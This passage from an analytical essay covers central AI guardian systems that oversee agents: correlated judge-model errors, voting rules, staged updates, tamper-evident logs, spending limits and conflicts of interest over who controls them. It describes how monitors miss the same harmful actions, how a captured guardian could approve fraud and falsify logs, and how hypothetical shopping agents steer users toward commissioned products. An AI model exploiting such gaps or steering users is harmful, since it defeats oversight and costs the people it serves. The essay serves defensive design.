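LiteLLM mainly passes requests to models, and the attackers in these incidents were after keys and computing power. None of the reports describes anyone changing a gateway's decisions about what agents may do. Someone who captured a guardian could change those decisions, for example by approving a transfer to their own account and recording it as routine. These incidents are strong evidence that attackers want central AI components and can sometimes capture them, but they probably understate the harm a captured guardian would cause.

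Recovery would also be hard. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on their systems as compromised and replace it. For a household, that would mean new passwords or keys for the bank, the email account and every shop, and the agents would be idle until this was done. The user would also need to find out what the attacker had done, and the guardian's own log would be poor evidence.

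### Loss of care elsewhere

A good guardian can make everyone around it less careful. CrowdStrike's failure is a small example. The company skipped a staged release partly because of its "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". That trust was understandable after four releases without trouble, but the validator had a bug.

The same thing can happen between a guardian and the products it protects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopping app's own checks miss 15% of harmful actions and a new guardian misses 17%. If their errors are independent, only about 2.6% of harmful actions get past both. But if the app's developer removes the old checks because they now seem redundant, the miss rate becomes 17%, which leaves the user slightly less safe than before the guardian was added.

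In a forecast for the security product market, Gartner predicts that by 2029 guardians will have made roughly half of today's security systems for agents unnecessary at more than 70% of companies, according to IT Brew (2026). If that happened, companies would also lose many of the systems that might have caught a guardian's mistakes.

People can come to rely on a check that no longer works. Gartner (2026) warns that when people must approve every action, approvals can degrade under time pressure or fatigue and create "a false sense of safety". A guardian could produce the same feeling of safety without the user having to click anything. Evidence for this is still mostly indirect, because few people have used an AI guardian for long.

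If the effect is real, it probably gets stronger as the guardian gets better. If the guardian makes a visible mistake every two years instead of every week, users get no regular reminder to read their bank statements, and the people who would have to take over during an outage will have had no practice.

### The case for one guardian anyway

Gartner's analysts recommend guardians, but in a February 2026 market guide quoted by IT Brew, they warned that without independent safeguards "supervisory agents could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, a page on an independent wiki, quotes a longer version of the passage that also mentions "overreliance on any single oversight mechanism". The wiki itself calls a guardian without such safeguards a single point of failure. One of its examples is a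 guardian with no limit on how many agents it can shut down, so that one mistake shuts down the whole fleet.

There are still good reasons to centralise, and the strongest is probably that a flaw has to be fixed in only one place. When attackers can exploit a flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, 1,000 households that each maintain their own guardian will not all install the correction in time, while a professional team could do it for everyone the same day. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could both stop the spread of a bad file centrally once they had found it. But the speed that makes central fixes useful also made their errors so damaging. Whether a maker can deliver fixes quickly without spreading errors just as quickly depends on how it designs its backups and releases.

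A central guardian can also combine records from different agents. It needs the records of all three agents to recognise that the £1,900 invoice is for a cancelled order. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, combining activity from different accounts caught more harmful projects than reading each conversation separately. The calculation with 1,000 agents leaves out this advantage, because separate guards are assumed to work as well as a shared one until they fail.

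Another advantage of a shared guardian is that it holds every agent to the same rules, so an attacker can't look for the agent with the weakest ones, as they could with separate guards. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* recommends a central gateway because its controls still apply when an attacker has compromised an individual agent, and because it can limit how much data that agent sends out.

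Gartner objects to applying the same controls to every agent. Uniform controls restrict simple agents needlessly, which tempts staff to build their own without permission, and they give more autonomous agents too much freedom. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of large organisations will demote or withdraw autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after something has gone wrong. This is a good objection to uniform rules but a weak one to a central guardian, which can easily apply strict rules to a banking agent and lenient ones to an agent that only summarises documents.

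Centralising oversight in one guardian also leaves people with fewer things to review. But Gartner advises companies to start with non-critical processes. For a household, that would mean trusting the guardian with the calendar for a few months before trusting it with the bank account.

Much of the disagreement about centralising comes from confusing sharing within a household with sharing across households. To recognise the fraudulent invoice, a guardian has to combine the records of one household's agents, but it doesn't need to share a server with a million other households or install the same update in the same minute. Sharing across households brings faster fixes and earlier warning of new frauds, but it also accounts for nearly all of the risk of a mass failure. If a household has its own guardian, one failure can leave its three agents unprotected, whereas a failure at a company that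 serves a million such households from one decision point can leave three million agents unprotected.

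## Backups, independent checks and their limits

A company that protects a million households from one decision point will want a backup, which can be of two kinds. The first is a spare guardian with the same software, rules and judge model, which takes over when the main one crashes. The second is a different safeguard that checks the same actions by another method or with other facts, so it may catch what the guardian misses. Engineers call the first approach redundancy and the second diversity.

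### What a spare copy fixes

A guardian that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If it has a spare that fails independently, both are down for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If one outage in ten takes down both, perhaps because they share a cloud provider, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, which is still only a tenth of the downtime without a spare.

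The spare is little help with the £1,900 invoice. If the guardian would approve the payment, a copy with the same rules and model probably would too, and it would also install the same faulty update. Spare hardware works well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not necessarily work as well against design faults in software, even when different people write each version.

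### When two checks multiply their protection

Suppose a guardian uses two judge models and blocks an action if either flags it. Suppose also that each judge misses 17% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's judge did in Anthropic's March test. If their errors are independent, 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 2.9% of harmful actions get past both.

This multiplication is valid only if a miss by one judge doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too. If both judges always miss the same actions, adding the second judge leaves the miss rate at 17%.

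The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, covers the cases in between. Let q be each judge's miss rate, and let β be the share of those misses that have a cause that defeats both judges at once. The remaining misses are independent. The chance that both judges miss a harmful action is then approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the rate of misses with a shared cause, and the second is the rate at which both judges miss for separate reasons. With q = 0.17 and β = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.085 + 0.085² = 0.092, or about 9.2%. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but even β = 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 4.0%, well above the 2.9% for independent judges.

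The nuclear industry led the study of common cause failures, because a shared cause can disable several of a reactor's backup systems at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling these failures to 1975.

### Twenty-seven programs and their shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

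Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, about ten times as many.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so the errors probably came more from the difficulty of the problem than from shared teaching.

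Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment covered a single small program. Some supporters of the method disputed the findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. The original paper concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that the method was useless.

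Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. They accepted 48 programs, written with five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

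Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. But the average for single programs would be about 173 without one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures. Other programs easily outvoted the bad one, but they could not outvote a mistake that most of the group had made. Almost a third of the groups still failed on some cases, typically about 419 per group.

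### Language models that err alike

Judge models from different makers have much in common because their makers train them on much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

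Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A guardian's maker will want the most accurate judges, but their remaining errors may also overlap the most.

Because of this overlap, a model marking answers without an answer key tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models, and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's. The correlation between this similarity and the score the judge gave averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

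In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

If the banking agent and its judge use the same model, the judge may be most lenient about the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. This extrapolates from the two studies, which used mainly exam questions and models from 2025 or earlier and did not test payments.

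Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a whole panel is worth. The formula takes the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ, and gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges are worth nine independent votes when the correlation between them, φ, is 0, and their worth falls to one vote as φ rises to 1. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

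All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Better methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some items were so ambiguous that people also disagreed about them, but Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the loss.

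*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested panels of three models on medical questions. Many of the panels' high-risk errors were unanimous.

Buying judges from different companies is therefore a weak remedy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that vendors share training text, base models and tests, and that a panel of any size still follows a specification written by others. If the guardian's policy allows agents to pay new accounts, nine judges from nine companies could all apply it correctly and approve the fraudulent invoice.

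### Fixed rules with a judge model

The most direct evidence for guardians comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026), which tested fixed rules and several judge models on 1,119 agent actions. A safeguard should have blocked 560 of them.

| Pair of safeguards | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judge models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
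| Fixed rules and a judge model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the result for the two judges corresponds to a β of about 0.46. A judge from another vendor overlapped with the others about as much as the others did with one another. The fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, had no detectable correlation with the judges.

The rules were also more useful than their accuracy alone suggests. Yang formed every possible group of three from four judges and counted the harmful actions each group let through. Across all groups, adding the fixed rules caught 86 of these misses, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. Yang then extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of judges had missed. A maker that tests each safeguard separately could easily spend money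 on improvements like this one.

These counts treat a harmful action as missed if the judge referred it to a person. One judge's miss rate was 9.8% by this method, but 1.4% if referrals counted as caught. For a household, the rate is probably somewhere in between. If the user approved 46% of the referred actions, the share of overreaching actions that participants approved in Yan's study of everyday tasks, the miss rate would be about 5%.

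Nobody tried to get past the safeguards in Yang's test, but an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set about cloud services, which they covered poorly. On another team's dataset, the misses of the rules and judges were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. Pairing rules with a judge is the best-supported combination so far, but a maker still has to measure how often both miss the same action instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

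Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that systems fail independently when failures are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that two safeguards both miss fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmful actions, a tester would need to run about 300,000 harmful test actions without both safeguards missing the same one.

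Safeguards can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested rules for approving payments. At equal safety, requiring approval based on two independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes. For the £1,900 invoice, the sources could be the email and the user's past payments. Only the email supports the new account number, so the guardian would hold the payment, however many judges found the email convincing.

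### How many objections should block an action

A guardian with several judges needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can block an action when any judge flags it, when a majority flag it, or only when all of them do. The table shows the results for three judges that each miss 17% of harmful actions and falsely block 0.4% of harmless ones. The "half shared" columns apply the beta-factor model with β = 0.5 to both kinds of error.

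| Rule for blocking | Misses, independent errors | Misses, half shared | False blocks, independent errors | False blocks, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 17% | 17% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Any of three objects | 0.5% | 9% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Two of three object | 7.7% | 11% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| All three object | 43% | 32% | Almost zero | 0.2% |

Requiring all three judges to object nearly eliminates false blocks if their errors are independent, but it lets through far more harm than a single judge would. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, blocking an action only if both of its stages object, while MAS-Guard does the opposite.

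The choice of voting rule matters less when judges share errors. If their errors are independent, letting any one judge block an action cuts misses from 7.7% under a majority vote to 0.5%. If half their errors are shared, it cuts misses only from about 11% to 9% and raises false blocks from 0.2% to 0.8%. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, that tradeoff is worthwhile only when a missed harm is more than about 300 times as bad as a false block.

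If a delay costs £10, the stricter rule is worth applying to the £1,900 invoice when more than about 1 in 630 such payments are fraudulent, which is plausible for payments to new accounts. A guardian could therefore let a single objection stop a payment to a new account and use a majority vote for routine work.

The false-block figures may be too low for a real system, because safeguards can affect one another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences for a chat model on harmless requests. The strictest defence refused 39% of them. When the defences ran separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one defence. With all seven running together, the system refused 83%. These defences were far stricter than a usable guardian could be, but the jump from 60% to 83% is a good reason to test the whole layer together.

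### Updates in stages

A maker can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to its own staff first, then to 1% of households, then to 10%, and then to everyone. If a million households use the product, a fault caught at the 1% stage would reach only 10,000 of them.

The stages would expose some faults much faster than others. A crash would be obvious within minutes. At 300 tool calls a day each, the 10,000 households would normally see about 12,000 false blocks a day in total, so the maker would also notice quickly if that number doubled. Missed frauds would take much longer to discover.

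The guardian's maker also needs to test each new version on known frauds before releasing it. If a version catches all 300 examples of one kind of fraud, it probably misses fewer than 1% of frauds of that kind, because a version that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. The test gives little evidence about frauds unlike the examples.

Everything that can change a verdict should go through these stages, including detection rules, which CrowdStrike had exempted, and the judge's instructions. The judge model can also change without the maker's knowledge. During Yang's experiment, a provider answered 50 of 112 batches with an older model than the one requested, and for 36 of these, only a field in the log showed the substitution. A guardian should record the exact model behind every verdict and treat an unexpected version as an untested update.

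Slow releases conflict with the need for quick fixes. One compromise is to let urgent updates add blocks but never permissions, and to send any update that loosens the rules through every release stage. An urgent update could still stop a million households' agents by mistake, so it needs at least a short trial. Each enforcement point should also keep the last working version so that it can revert without contacting the maker.

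### Local rules and spending limits

When the guardian is unreachable, the enforcement points need not choose between letting everything through and stopping everything. NVIDIA recommends that a missing or out-of-date control should trigger a safer state that people have approved in advance. For a household, the local rules could be short:

- Agents can read the calendar and check balances.
- They can pay up to £100 to an account the user has paid before.
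- Everything else waits until the guardian returns.

An £80 electricity bill would go through during an outage, and the £1,900 invoice would wait. An attacker who brought down the guardian could make only the payments these rules allow. The enforcement point needs its own list of known accounts, digitally signed so that no agent can add to it. The enforcement point should hold all payments if the list is too old, for example more than a week.

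Local rules offer less protection if an attacker captures the guardian, because they apply only when it stops answering. A spending limit at the bank works even when the guardian is captured. Suppose the user limits payments by agents to £500 a day and can change the limit only in the bank's app. An attacker who controlled the guardian for three days could take at most £1,500 from that household, even if the guardian approved every request. The £1,900 invoice exceeds the daily limit, so the user would have to approve it at the bank.

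The limit caps each household's losses, but a captured guardian with a million customers could still send out £500 million in a day. Banks would therefore also need to notice when many customers' agents start paying the same new account. Other harms are harder to cap. A limit on how much data an agent can send might prevent the theft of a whole mailbox, but one medical letter would fit within almost any limit.

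### Planted tests and tamper-evident logs

A guardian can stop working properly without any update or outage, for instance if someone changes its settings. The maker can check for this by regularly sending it a simulated fraudulent invoice payable to a test account, so that no money can leave the household. If misses are independent, a healthy guardian with a 17% miss rate would miss three tests in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so three misses would be strong evidence of a fault. The tests need to vary and to resemble ordinary invoices, because a guardian could learn to recognise a standard test and still miss real fraud.

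A log is useful after a fraud only if the attacker could not rewrite it. Encrypting the log would not prevent that if the attacker had the guardian's keys, but a chain of fingerprints can expose the change:

1. For each decision, the guardian writes an entry and calculates a short code, the fingerprint, from that entry and the previous fingerprint.
2. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to a place it cannot edit, such as an append-only record at another company.
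3. After an incident, an investigator recalculates the chain from the log. If someone has changed an old entry, the result will not match the outside copy.

The other company stores only fingerprints, so it does not need to read the user's mail. This protects the history up to the last fingerprint sent, but an attacker could still rewrite the most recent hour. A captured guardian could also record a theft as an approved payment from the start, so the investigator should compare the log with the bank's own statement. NVIDIA similarly wants unalterable records kept below the boundary that agents cannot cross.

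### Who guards the guardian

Another AI model could supervise the guardian, but it would also make mistakes, as would any model supervising it. Under the beta-factor model, a long chain of similar supervisors would achieve little. If each of n models can block an action, their joint miss rate is approximately βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ. With q = 0.17 and β = 0.5, one model misses 17%, two miss 9.2%, and three miss 8.6%. Adding more never brings the rate below βq, or 8.5%, and each addition causes more false blocks.

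The model is too pessimistic if the shared cause doesn't affect some of the added supervisors. But Kohli's panel had a similar limit, and in either case the chain has to end with something other than another judge.

One place to end it is a small program that people can verify. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of Tether's policy in Lean, so nobody needs another AI model to check those properties. Their guarantee still depends on other software, including the operating system's kernel, the tools that trace commands and hold network requests, the translation of commands into basic actions, and Lean itself. Most of these are ordinary programs that many engineers use and examine, and a persuasive email cannot change how they work.

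A household guardian's core could be much smaller than Tether. It might check only that the payee is on the approved list, the amount is under the limit and the user's signature is valid. The core should also hold the credentials, so that nobody can get them by fooling the judge. The judge could then block a payment that the core allows, but could not override its refusal. The judge would still be useful for catching problems the core cannot detect, such as an inflated bill from an approved supplier.

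Outside auditors can check what a proof does not cover, such as whether the rules make sense and whether the maker follows its own release stages. Reading random decisions would be a slow way to find mistakes. If 1 call in 1,000 is harmful and the guardian misses 17% of those, only about 1 approved call in 5,900 is harmful. Auditors would do better to focus on payments to new accounts and cases where the rules and the judge disagreed. If they read the log with an AI model similar to the guardian's, they may miss the same frauds. The value of an audit also depends on who hires the auditors and who owns the parts they examine.

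Hard limits on damage require the least trust, because they do not depend on anyone recognising a fraud. The bank's £500 limit works even if the core has a bug that the auditors missed, provided the bank enforces the limit correctly. The drawback is that the user has to approve every larger payment. For most households that might mean a few requests a month, few enough to read each one properly.

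## Who controls the guardian and whose interests it serves

A guardian can work as designed and still fail its users, because someone else wrote its rules. Its miss rate counts only the actions that its policy treats as harmful, so the rate could be 0% even if the guardian lets through actions that harm users and profit its owner.

### A costlier washing machine

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a washing machine that costs under £500 and holds at least 8 kg. Two equally good machines qualify. One costs £380 and the shopping platform earns no commission on it, while the other costs £450 and the platform earns £36. The agent orders the £450 machine.

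If the platform also owned the guardian, the order would pass every check. The user asked for a washing machine, the price is within the budget, the shop is genuine, and the money goes to a known account. But the user would have paid £70 more than necessary so that the platform could earn £36, and would probably never find out, because the machine works.

A search page can label its advertisements, but labelling is harder in a chat. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that the same model answers the question, selects the products and decides how to describe them. It adds that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, though they earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

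A guardian that worked for the user could hold any purchase that pays a commission and show the user the cheapest product that meets the same requirements. To do this, it would need to know about the commission, which the platform may not disclose.

Steering can also begin before the agent chooses a product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that asks about the sponsored product's strengths. If the £450 machine is quieter, the agent could ask whether noise matters and never mention running costs, which the user cares about more. A model with no information about the commission would recommend the quiet machine because it fits the user's answers. A guardian that only compared the order with those answers would approve it, so the guardian would have to examine the questions too.

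The paper uses a synthetic test and makes no claim about harm to real shoppers. In some test cases the sponsored product is the best one, so a rule that blocked every commission would stop some good purchases.

### Four possible owners

| Owner | What it can see | What it wants | How a user could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What agents using its model read and write, but little about agents built on other models | More use of its models, and no scandals | Complain to the developer, or switch to agents built on another model |
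| Employer or platform | Whatever agents do in its accounts or on its site | An employer wants its data and money safe; a platform wants sales and commissions | Complain to the owner; leaving may mean changing jobs or losing years of saved history |
| Independent provider | The accounts that the user connects | Subscriptions, and few frauds that customers could blame on it | Cancel and move to a rival |
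| The user | Everything their own agents do, but nothing about frauds against other people | Protection at low cost, with few interruptions | Change the rule |

A developer knows its own model's weaknesses best, but frequent blocks by the guardian would make that model look unreliable, so the developer has a reason to be lenient. An independent provider doesn't have that conflict, but it has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and it could start taking money from shops that want to be on its approved list.

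These roles can overlap. Google sells advertising and makes both Chrome's agent and the Critic that checks it. A user would have difficulty checking whether the Critic favours advertisers, though the overlap alone doesn't show that it does.

Users have the fewest conflicts of interest but are the least able to maintain a guardian. A fraudster on the phone could also persuade them to switch it off. Most people would probably choose the rules while a company runs the software, so their control would depend on how much the company can do without their agreement.

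### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft announced its Guardian Agents on 19 October 2026 as part of Project Perception, its security system built from AI agents. Riley (2026) describes the controls in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*. Microsoft's tools first look for agents on employees' computers and can recognise 60 types, including Claude Code and Codex. They then give each agent a risk score, which rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. The score combines information about identities, devices, networks and cloud services. Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*, adds that the system keeps a record people can review later.

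When an agent's score changes, the Guardian Agents investigate. They can recommend containing the agent or do it themselves. A related feature tightens an agent's access as its risk rises. Riley and Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) list these responses:

- The agent can still read data but can't change anything.
- It can reach less data and fewer parts of the network, and its temporary permissions end early.
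- Its high-impact actions wait for approval by a verified person.
- The system isolates the agent or stops it entirely.

The controls require either a subscription at $99 per user per month or an add-on to other Microsoft products, according to Digital Matters. In October they were in private preview, and Microsoft planned to make them more widely available at its November conference.

Nine days before the launch, Microsoft's chief executive gave the reasoning in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, so a provider's assurances don't relieve customers of responsibility. Companies therefore need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He wants the customer to decide what a model may access and do, and controls outside the model to enforce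 those decisions. He also wants no single model to control both a system's behaviour and the evidence people use to judge it. In the washing machine example, the platform supplies the agent, sets the rules for its purchases and keeps the record, which this principle would rule out.

Microsoft sells the guardian as a remedy for the risks it warns about. For that reason, Neely (2026), in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, advises discounting the warning. Neely still gives it weight, because companies rarely criticize products they have invested billions in unless they believe the criticism. Microsoft's security chief, Hayete Gallot, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin. Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* also describes the warning as startling from a company with so much at stake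 in AI.

I think this reply is weaker than it looks, because a business that is nervous about agents may buy more of them once it can also buy a guardian. The warning could therefore increase Microsoft's sales of both. Sofi makes a similar point in ProMarket about Nadella's earlier advice that businesses should be able to switch easily between models. Sofi agrees with the advice but notes that Microsoft's cloud business benefits whichever model wins.

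The principle doesn't depend on Microsoft's motives, since Anderson's 1972 study also put the controls outside the programs they supervise. The motives matter more when Microsoft applies the principle to itself. If its Guardian Agents supervise its own Copilot agents, one company supplies both the agents and much of the authority over them. Nadella also warns that having one opaque model watch another can create "nested black boxes", and this could apply to the Guardian Agents because they are themselves AI. Microsoft's partial answer, as Riley reports, is that people keep control of the policy and the approval rules.

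### Employees and customers

Those people work for the organisation that buys the product. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), Microsoft presents the controls as a way for organisations to contain the risk from agents. The organisation's customers often benefit too, because a guardian that stops an agent from leaking records also protects the people in them.

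The organisation's and the customer's interests conflict when the organisation's policy is the problem. Suppose a subscription company tells its service agent to make three discount offers before accepting a cancellation. An agent that cancelled at the first request would depart from the organisation's intent, so its risk score could rise for treating the customer well. The customer has no agreement with the guardian's owner and probably doesn't know the guardian exists.

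Suppose an employee asks a work agent to collect two years of timesheets for a claim about unpaid overtime. The employee is allowed to read them, but the guardian might flag the sudden collection as a possible data leak and alert the employer, who is the other party to the dispute.

Employers have good reasons to monitor agents that can reach company data, so giving each employee control of the guardian is unlikely to work. More realistically, employers could protect staff by telling them what the guardian records and having someone outside their line of management review alerts that involve pay or complaints. Until that happens, employees would be wise not to use a work agent in a dispute with their employer.

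### The case for loyalty to the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that the first successful agents will, by default, serve the companies that control them. Those companies already have the users and the data, and they have large AI investments to recover. Kapoor and colleagues call these agents "platform agents" and propose "agent advocates" that act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

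Intermediaries can be compared on three scales: whether they represent one side or go back and forth between both, whether they serve the people they represent or themselves, and whether they are a neutral channel or determine what the two sides can do. A guardian is far from neutral on the last scale, because its purpose is to decide which actions are possible. Its loyalty therefore matters even more than that of an agent that only gives advice.

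Kapoor and colleagues see this danger in platform agents. The guardrails that stop an agent from doing harm could also let a company enforce its own rules in advance, whether or not those rules are legitimate. For example, a platform could use its guardian to block an agent from contacting a seller outside the platform and cite fraud prevention. Some of those blocks would prevent fraud, which would make the commercial motive hard to prove.

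Switching to another company would become harder over time. An agent that has worked for someone for years has adapted to their habits, so a new one would give worse service at first. The same is true of a guardian that has learned which payments are normal.

One way to secure loyalty is to make it a legal duty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to act in another person's interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) sets out four fiduciary duties for developers of AI assistants. A guardian's maker could owe the same duties:

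- **Loyalty:** It may not put its commission ahead of the user's interests.
- **Care:** It has to make decisions with adequate knowledge, which for a guardian would include measuring what it misses.
- **Good faith:** It may change the rules only for proper reasons, so a payment from a shop would not be enough.
- **Candour:** It has to tell the user about the commission.

Kapoor and colleagues concede a weakness in their proposal, which is that a company that starts out building loyal agents faces the same commercial pressures as a platform and may later change direction. The legal duty of good faith would still apply after the change, if someone enforced it.

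*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) places duties on the companies that design and deploy AI software, in response to the objection that software itself can't owe them. The companies could still try to keep users engaged, but only as far as this served users' best interests.

A guardian that serves the user could also supervise an agent that favours the platform. For example, it could hold the washing machine order if the platform's agent had recommended the wrong machine. This works only if the order passes through the guardian, and an agent running on the platform's servers can bypass the guardian. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' own agents, and perhaps to make platforms open their systems to authorised agents.

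### Harm to others, paternalism and cost

A guardian that considers only its user's interests could allow a lot of harm to other people. For example, it might let an agent book tables at four restaurants and cancel three at the last minute, or invent a defect to get a refund, because both could suit the user. Kapoor and colleagues accept that loyal agents don't solve the problem of malicious use and may even embolden people who intend harm. They still call agent advocates, with suitable safeguards, a "pareto improvement", meaning that nobody ends up worse off. This seems too strong, since at least the platforms would lose money.

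A lawyer owes loyalty to a client but may not lie to a court. Similarly, a guardian could have a short list of hard blocks, like Claude Code's, that its user can't switch off. These could cover fraud, impersonation and theft. The list should probably come from the law, because a company that could add to it freely might add blocks that protect its own commercial interests.

Paternalism is the opposite risk. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* considers someone who asks for advice on the best vape and is refused because vaping is unhealthy. It argues that a fiduciary is an adviser who should respect the user's choices, not a moral authority. A guardian could apply this by checking whether the user chose an action, not whether the choice is wise. It should let the agent buy a vape the user ordered, but ask the user if the agent adds a second one to qualify for free delivery.

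This distinction is less useful when a fraudster has persuaded the user to send money, because the user does want to make the payment. A delay the user agreed to in advance, such as 24 hours for large transfers to new accounts, would give them time to reconsider. People with a gambling problem could set similar limits for themselves.

Somebody also has to pay for a guardian that serves the user's interests. At $3.22 per thousand calls, the most accurate judge in the *ScopeJudge* experiment would cost a household making 300 calls a day about $350 a year. If fixed rules approved nine in ten calls without using the judge, the bill would fall to about $35, not counting staff, support or refunds.

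Many people would choose a free guardian instead, and its maker would have to earn the money elsewhere. Fewer than ten commissions like the one on the washing machine would cover even the $350. Banks might be better sponsors, because a bank that has to refund fraud victims would save money when the guardian stopped a fraudulent payment. But the bank might also want the guardian to favour its own loans and accounts.

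### Limits on the controller's power

A guardian's design can limit what any owner can do alone. Many companies don't let the person who approves an invoice also make the payment. Similarly, one body could write a guardian's policy and another could run the software. For a household, a consumer organisation might write the basic rules, the user could add personal ones, and a company would operate the system. The enforcement points would accept a policy only if its author had digitally signed it, so the operator couldn't quietly exempt sponsored products.

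The operator would still need to respond quickly to new frauds, so it could be allowed to add a block by itself for, say, 72 hours. The block would then lapse unless the policy's author signed it. This also limits how long the operator could block a rival shop under the pretext of security. Separating the operator from the author gives little protection if the author depends on the operator for most of its funding.

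Users should be able to read the rules, although publishing all of them would help some attackers. A fraudster who knows that the guardian reviews payments over £1,000 will ask for £990. The maker could publish every rule that affects whose interests the guardian serves and show the fraud thresholds only to inspectors. There is no security reason to hide a rule that favours a partner shop, because it doesn't need to be secret to work.

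Each block should come with a reason that the user can check. For the washing machine, the notice could read: "Another machine that meets your requirements costs £70 less. The maker of your shopping agent earns £36 from this sale. Buy this one anyway?" The notice should also identify the rule behind the block and who wrote it. A judge model's explanation would not be enough, because it may not match what caused the verdict.

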